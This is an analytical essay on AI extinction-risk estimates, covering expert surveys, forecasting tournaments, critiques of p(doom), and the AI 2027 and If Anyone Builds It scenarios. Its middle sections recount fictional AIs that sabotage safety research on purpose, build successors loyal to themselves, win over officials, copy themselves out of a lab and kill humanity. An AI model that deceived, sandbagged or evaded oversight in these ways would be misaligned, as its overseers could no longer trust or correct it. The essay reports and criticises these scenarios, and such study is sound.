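If Ana puts p(doom) at 30% and Ben puts it at 4%, they may disagree less sharply than a listener would think. People who give the same number can also hold very different beliefs. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone has a p(doom) of 10%. So does someone who thinks superintelligence has only a 10% chance of ever existing but would certainly kill everyone if it did. The second person has a much stronger reason to want it banned.

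Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published such a breakdown in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes his estimate of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He also estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time, which a newspaper headline reported as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom".

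The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's own impression is that the risk exceeds 50%, but he says 10 to 20% because other experts are less worried. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios.

### What AI researchers say

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them responded. Each was randomly given one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

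| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so by the conjunction rule the last figure should not be higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The difference in medians may also exaggerate the difference in opinion, since people answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. But the difference suggests that the answers are rough.

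Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the questions and the funding biased the results towards alarm. AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement known for its concern about AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

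That is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the result by answering in greater numbers. But it also means the 5% figure comes from AI researchers who had barely considered the subject, which makes it weaker as an expert judgement. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and adds that many respondents may not have been thinking of literal extinction. Karanam, a researcher at University College London who studied written answers from nearly 4,000 AI researchers, found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

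### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

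| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) acknowledges that few people changed their minds after months of argument. The format may partly explain this, since about half the experts dropped out and some participants later complained of hastily written notes and slow replies in comment threads. But a wide gap also remained after a smaller follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed worked together. The institute reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

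The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that their answers depended heavily on how it asked. When it gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. That drop would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers made the same error, because someone who means a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, though nobody seems to have run the test on experts.

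The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

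Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did well did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that AI will kill anyone.

### The newest forecasts

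The institute now questions a standing panel every month or so. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

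| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are more useful than a bare p(doom) because they state the outcome, the deadline and the condition. A reader who has become more confident of rapid progress can shift their estimate towards the lower row without guessing what the experts assumed.

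Another 2026 study, by MIT researchers, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, its 272 experts counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They rated 18 of 24 kinds of risk as more than 10% likely. The first threshold is one megadeath, and a severe cyberattack could cross the second without killing anybody. A headline about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could be based on either study.

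Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A high figure is unsurprising from this group, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

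The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. They gave their reasons in July 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if a policy restricts what people may do, officials must be able to explain the probability behind it to the people it burdens. They know of only three ways to do so.

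A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does with records of other drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths from today's AI would probably give a very low figure that applies to the wrong technology.

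A forecaster with no reference class might use a tested theory, but there is none for AI comparable to the one astronomers use for giant asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk from these asteroids, even though nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency.

The remaining possibility is to trust people who have forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. For an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the second forecaster overstates the risk tenfold. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is based on the squared error, so on average this mistake costs only

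(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

on a scale from 0 to 1. Luck on other questions easily hides a difference that small. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and among safety researchers a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions have the burden of proof.

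Most of this is convincing, and it resembles Rapoport's complaint that nobody has a record of thermonuclear wars. Their advice to prefer superforecasters to AI experts, if one must choose, has held up less well now that some of the tournament's questions have answers. They do support forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check, and Narayanan helped write the founding paper for the 339-expert panel.

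Grace's reply is that there is no alternative to guessing, because a decision about whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already a bet on what will happen. An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose a safety rule would cost $500 billion and halve the chance, *p*, of a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. The rule is worth having if

½ × *p* × $20 trillion > $500 billion

which means if *p* is above 5%. A government that expects the rule to work but rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if *p* were below 5%, even if it refuses to name a figure.

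The example also shows that a decision may not need a precise estimate. It depends only on whether *p* is above 5%, so estimates of 12% and 40% lead to the same choice. But the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe, 12% and 2.1%, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. In the example, these would be rules with a burden small enough for both groups to accept.

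That is sensible where such rules exist. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk, and a reader objected that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as hard to estimate as they say. Their argument about consent has a similar weakness, because a company needs a good reason to do something that might endanger everyone, just as a government needs one to restrict the company.

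### Past predictions of apocalypse

Another reason to distrust the numbers, Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), is that people have predicted the end of civilisation for a century and have always been wrong. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected air attacks in the next war to wipe out civilisation. Later generations feared radioactive fallout over the whole planet, mass famine in the 1970s, the exhaustion of metals and fuel, and a world too hot to live in.

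Each time, he thinks, careful thinkers first describe something that could destroy civilisation in principle. Then they or others give a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, and the caveats disappear as the story spreads. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest. He thinks surveys such as Grace's add graphs to what is really a shared feeling that the end is near.

The usual reply is that a correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each heard five warnings of extinction, and each warning had a 20% chance of being right, about 330 planets would survive all five. Historians on those planets would find that all five predictions were false, just as they would if the warnings had been nonsense. Survival is still more likely where the warnings are nonsense, and philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer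 from that.

This reply applies only to predictions that everyone will die. Most of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list, such as famines and empty mines, would have left plenty of witnesses. The failure of those predictions is fair evidence that intelligent people exaggerate and that their colleagues often don't notice. Some of the predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself mentions that rich countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

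His argument also depends on a reference class, and "popular fears of technology" is a loose one that includes both coal shortages and hydrogen bombs. He admits that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. The history is a good reason to start sceptical, but it can't show that a particular argument about AI is wrong.

### Percentages and megadeaths

Kahn's casualty tables listed how many people a war might kill, but not how likely it was. A p(doom) is the probability of a disaster that is usually assumed to kill everyone. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, five times the worst row in Kahn's table. Yet a percentage looks much milder on the page than a death toll, and Khan could call 15% optimistic.

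Kahn's critics were offended that he seemed to find some number of deaths acceptable, and they accused him of presenting guesses as research. People who state a p(doom) mostly admit that they are guessing, but they offend listeners by casually mentioning a high chance of everyone's death as a personal opinion and then going back to work. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. According to the same article, people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders hear a safety alarm.

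In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) asked five chatbots for their p(doom) within a decade, limiting each answer to two sentences. Grok's answer was about 2%, Kimi's 1 to 5%, Claude's well under 5% and ChatGPT's about 10%. Gemini gave no estimate of its own but cited some researchers' estimates of more than 50%. Ferguson concluded that the models "admit" to a range from below 10% to above 50%, although none of them gave an estimate of its own higher than 10%.

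Kahn defended numbers as the only accurate way to convey even a hunch, and the same defence applies to P(doom). "I'm worried about AI" could mean 1% or 60%, and listeners need to know which. But Green's question to Kahn, why 20 million and not 60 million, is even harder to answer about a bare percentage. Peierls could look for weak points in Kahn's assumptions about factories and fallout by examining them one at a time, whereas someone who hears only "10%" has no assumptions to examine and can do little except ask what the speaker thinks will happen.

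## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Two works published in 2025 describe at length how AI could wipe out humanity. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) released *AI 2027*, a scenario that begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and, in one of its two versions, ends with human extinction in 2030. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they include a fictional account of how one might do it.

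Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*. In a rougher scenario he wrote in 2021, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. For *AI 2027*, the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had answered Ted Chiang, rewrote the drafts to make them more fun to read.

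### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI to speed up the research that produces the next. The scenario expresses the speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | Newest AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
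|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with further training | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

At the last of these speeds, OpenBrain makes about a year's progress every week. It doesn't dare stop, because China stole Agent-2 in February and is only two months behind.

In training, OpenBrain mostly rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and can check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore comes to care about research and influence, and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It quietly does bad work on the safety research that might expose it. The researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some of this work, as if it had been trying to fail. Someone leaks their memo about this to the press,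 and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, which *AI 2027* tells first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Within months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, let their AIs run special economic zones that soon produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a single new AI replaces both. The deal is a sham because both AIs are misaligned and the new one serves them. In mid-2030, when the new AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them in a biological attack.

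In the slowdown ending the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in outside experts and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 had reached 70-fold, but it reasons in English that people can read. Humans survive, though a small group may end up with enormous power.

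The authors found the hopeful ending harder to write. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they first wanted a version in which humanity would survive even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months. They couldn't find one with politics they believed, so in the published version a short pause happens to be enough. Lifland thought this was worth knowing, and it is probably the best evidence for the authors' view that writing out a story exposes gaps. Someone can recommend slowing down if there are warning signs without specifying how long the slowdown must last or what China does in the meantime.

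### Sable

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins when a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, running overnight on a huge number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form its makers can't easily read. During the night it concludes that it could better achieve its goals with more resources and no supervision. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money and computers, and pays or persuades people to help it without telling them what it is. Eventually it releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI, and it no longer needs people once machines can do the remaining work.

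In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has to escape, but Agent-4 in *AI 2027* stays where it is. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but less likely, because an AI that people trust has more to gain by staying and designing its successor.

They also disagree about the ending. Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in their title. But Lifland told AXRP that even if a misaligned AI took over, he thought it less than 50% likely to kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Some of the scenario's authors therefore consider one of its details, the biological attack, less likely than not.

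### The chess argument

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the Sable scenario as a forecast. They think extinction is easy to predict but the path to it is hard to predict. Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, can easily predict that Stockfish will win but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish.

The ratings used in chess make this exact. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

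1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

For a gap of 800 points this is 1/101, or about 1%. The formula contains nothing about openings or sacrifices.

*AI 2027* makes the same comparison but draws a different conclusion. Late in the story, it admits that guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than any human is like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player. It guesses anyway, explaining that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had said only that the AI would find a way to win. The detail is meant to let readers point to the step where they disagree and check years later who was right.

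The chess argument is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence can't be dangerous unless someone can name its weapon. But people trust chess ratings because they rest on a long record of games, and humanity has no such record against a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with the power stations, factories and armies. A strong player who starts a queen ahead has a decent chance against a far better opponent.

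*AI 2027* is more useful here because it has to explain how the AI gets the means to take over. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but it holds back because humans could probably still shut it down. It spends the next two years persuading them to give it factories and weapons. Readers can argue about whether any government would do that, or whether a frightened one would do it quickly, which the chess comparison leaves out.

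### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the scenario as a thriller that its authors had made to look like science. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that the story needs eight separate breakthroughs or decisions, gives each a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent:

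0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 1 in 26 billion, and Marcus concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The multiplication follows from the conjunction rule, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5% assigned to each step. At 50% for each step the answer is about 1 in 256, and at 80% it is 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI good enough to do research reliably would make several of the later breakthroughs easier. Marcus himself writes that if good research agents come late, "everything in the rest of the essay gets moved back". Such a delay would make the date in the title wrong but wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. The outcome whose probability he calculates also includes the domesticated human-like creatures in the epilogue, and people can worry about AI without believing in that detail.

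He is more convincing when he complains that *AI 2027* gives no probability for the whole chain of events. It gives probabilities only for some milestones, such as the arrival of a superhuman coder.

Lifland concedes that most of the scenario's details are unlikely. When AXRP's host asked how literally to take them, he said the team had tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible given its level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely for the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, but for others they had to pick something. He recalled giving the AI's specific goals in the scenario only a 10 or 20% chance.

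He also described a problem with always choosing the likeliest next event. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it probably won't happen, and a careful author leaves it out every time. But over the five years of the story, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. A story made entirely of likely months is therefore an unlikely five years. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, but he notes that each one gives critics more ammunition.

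### The curve that went to infinity

Marcus mostly attacked the story, while the blogger titotal attacked the calculations behind its dates in a long post in June 2025. Those calculations relied on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the programming tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to *AI 2027*, this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since.

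In one version of their forecast, the authors assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for all the doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The series never ends, but its sum never exceeds 40 months. By then the AI can do tasks of any length. titotal pointed out that this happens however short the tasks are at the start, so the model would predict superhuman programmers within a few years even if today's AI could do only a fraction of a second of work. titotal also found little justification for the 10%, and noticed that a graph the authors had published didn't match their model.

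An infinite task length is less absurd than it sounds, because people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, and an AI that matched them at everything would have no maximum task length either. That is a reason to expect the curve to go to infinity eventually, but it doesn't support expecting this within 40 months.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team changed the model in response, but that the post was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The team has since become more critical of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of programming.

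The faulty graph affected how accurate the forecast looked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that, by early 2026, task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a curve the model had actually produced, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one on the graph. Depending on the curve, the same measurements could show that progress was on schedule or about a third slower than forecast. Still, titotal could find these mistakes because the authors had published their model. Green had complained that nobody could check Kahn's figures this way.

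### Science fiction

Marcus thinks the scenario hides its technical gaps with invented jargon. His main example is "neuralese recurrence", which he compares to *Star Trek*'s positronic brain. The comparison is unfair, because the term describes a real idea that *AI 2027* explains in some detail. An AI that reasons by writing text can pass only a small amount of information from one step to the next. If it passed on long lists of numbers instead, it could transmit over 1,000 times more information, but people could no longer read its reasoning. Researchers at Meta had tried this in 2024. *AI 2027* judged that no leading company was using it yet, and guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. Marcus can fairly doubt that date.

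Some people who share the authors' worries also found the Sable story too much like science fiction. Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a mostly favourable review but thought the story needlessly dramatic, partly because a single technical advance suddenly makes the AI much more capable. Boaz Barak had the same reservation.

Stephen Marche's review in The New York Times was much harsher. He compared the book to a Scientology manual and complained about its odd parables and the QR codes that link to more material online. Like many of the objections to Kahn's book, these are mostly about presentation. They matter to authors who want to persuade the public, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

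*AI 2027* replies to the charge of science fiction in a footnote, which says that the language models of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012. That is true, and it shows that sounding like science fiction is weak evidence against a prediction. It is not evidence for one either, since much of the science fiction from any decade has not come true.

### The double bind

People call a warning of extinction empty if it doesn't say how extinction would happen. One reason Lifland gave for writing *AI 2027* was that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. But when authors describe a specific scenario, critics attack the details as if the whole case depended on them.

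When Steven Levy of Wired asked Yudkowsky in 2025 how he expected to die, he imagined something the size of a mosquito or a dust mite landing on the back of his neck. He didn't think it was worth working out how it would work, since a superintelligence would use methods he couldn't foresee. This answer is reasonable by analogy with chess, where one can expect a much stronger player to win without predicting the moves, but it also sounds ridiculous. Levy wrote that the authors' scenario seemed too bizarre to be true, though he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

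Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly complain when critics attack a detail that could easily have been different. If the disease in the Sable story couldn't work, Sable might have tried something else. But the argument does depend on some details, such as AI improving in sudden jumps. If AI improves gradually, Galvanic would probably see a weaker Sable misbehave first and have time to react. Proving that sudden jumps don't happen would weaken the story much more than finding a mistake in its biology.

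Authors can help readers by saying which details matter. *AI 2027* does this for neuralese. It says that if AIs still reason in honest, readable English when they take over AI research, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Critics then know which assumption to challenge. The scenario is much less clear about which political details matter, such as the decision to let AIs run the special economic zones.

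Readers can also ask whether an author would change their mind if every path they described were blocked. Someone who always answers that the AI would find another way has stopped treating the paths as evidence. The chess argument encourages this answer because it applies however many paths fail. Writing several scenarios helps a little. The European think tank CFG has published five, and in one of them funding for giant data centres becomes harder to find and Europe almost catches up.

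### Dates as a test

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date for superintelligence, so it can't be refuted by a particular year passing without it. *AI 2027* has a date in its title, which many readers immediately misunderstood. They took 2027 to be the year by which the authors thought powerful AI more likely than not, but it was the single most likely year, or mode. The authors' medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to the notes to *AI 2027*. The mode and the median can differ by years when a forecaster thinks progress might stall for a long time.

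The authors have revised their forecasts several times since:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches or beats experts at nearly everything is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of programming 3 to 5 years later than the old model did |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI is about 2030, and Lifland's about 2035 |
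| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly shorter again |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but the forecast timelines got longer during 2025 and shorter during 2026.

The forecast's largest shift later and its largest shift earlier had the same main cause, a revised view of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lengthened the forecast in December largely because the group had become less optimistic about this speed-up. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began to reverse the change. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of the speed-up, which Lifland,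 Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the biggest single reason for their new forecast. They now think a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI now accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use for the acceleration due to AI. They reckon this is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier,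 the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

METR's estimate of 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, according to 凤凰网. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. Even so, AI agents were speeding up research at a leading laboratory by the end of 2026, although Marcus had written in 2025 that agents of this kind would probably be "just a demo" for years.

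Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their descriptions accurate, including the one of AI assistants that few people would use. Authors shouldn't be the only judges of their own forecasts, but they published the full list.

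*AI 2027* also wrongly put one company, the fictional OpenBrain, well ahead of its American rivals. By early 2026 several companies were close together, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges. This matters for the plot because a government that can consult three similar AIs is less likely to depend on one.

Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

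The beginning of 2028 would be a good time to reconsider. Imagine a reader who is undecided between the authors' view, on which a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and a sceptical view on which it has a 5% chance. If 2027 passes without one, and nobody has slowed down on purpose, the reader's confidence in the authors' view should fall from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

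or 24%. If one does arrive, it should rise to 93%. Neither result would show whether the AI will kill anyone. The test concerns how fast AI improves, which is the part of the story that comes with dates, and people who accept the authors' speeds can still reject their account of what Agent-4 would want.

Some people don't think there is time to wait for the result. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano said in November that AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

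### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the opposite kind of scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what its authors think *should* happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors stipulate that the United States always makes good choices, but every other country has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it would benefit.

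The two countries agree to put AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a dangerously powerful AI. The agreement therefore has roughly that long to achieve its purpose. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development once AIs are about as able as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

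Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). The step-by-step form again lets readers see where the plan might fail. Critics can ask how anyone knows the hidden share is 1.5% and not 5%, which would shorten the decade. They can also compare the plan with the group's later forecast. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment for inspecting the data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and four months after publishing the plan, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher within about a year.

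## Jacob Coxon's 2026 warning and the demand for specifics

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He did not describe how AI might kill everyone, whereas *AI 2027* had described an AI takeover almost month by month.

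Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that night that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

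Coxon's deadline was about four years away, and Hubinger's was ten. Coxon gave no probability, saying only "could". If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly across the decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. He probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, because NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about a superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

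The next morning Axios called the news "self-evidently scary" but said such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". It still called it reckless to ignore people who have seen models that the public hasn't. Coxon gave a round of television interviews, and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views and Hubinger's had 37 million. X counts views, not people, so the audience was smaller, but earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

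The lack of a scenario can't explain the difference, since Leike and Sharma hadn't offered one either. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right because Americans had turned against data centres that spring. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The answers show that the public was annoyed with the AI industry, but not how many people believed Coxon. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave a simpler explanation, that "fear sells".

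Lichtenberg also mentions a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

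In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Fortune's AI reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had given her nothing to answer with when a friend asked for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". He named no project to shut down, no law that would help and no executive who should resign. He didn't publish any emails or describe managers ignoring a warning. Forlini wanted "receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots", a phrase she borrowed from a reality television star.

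The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

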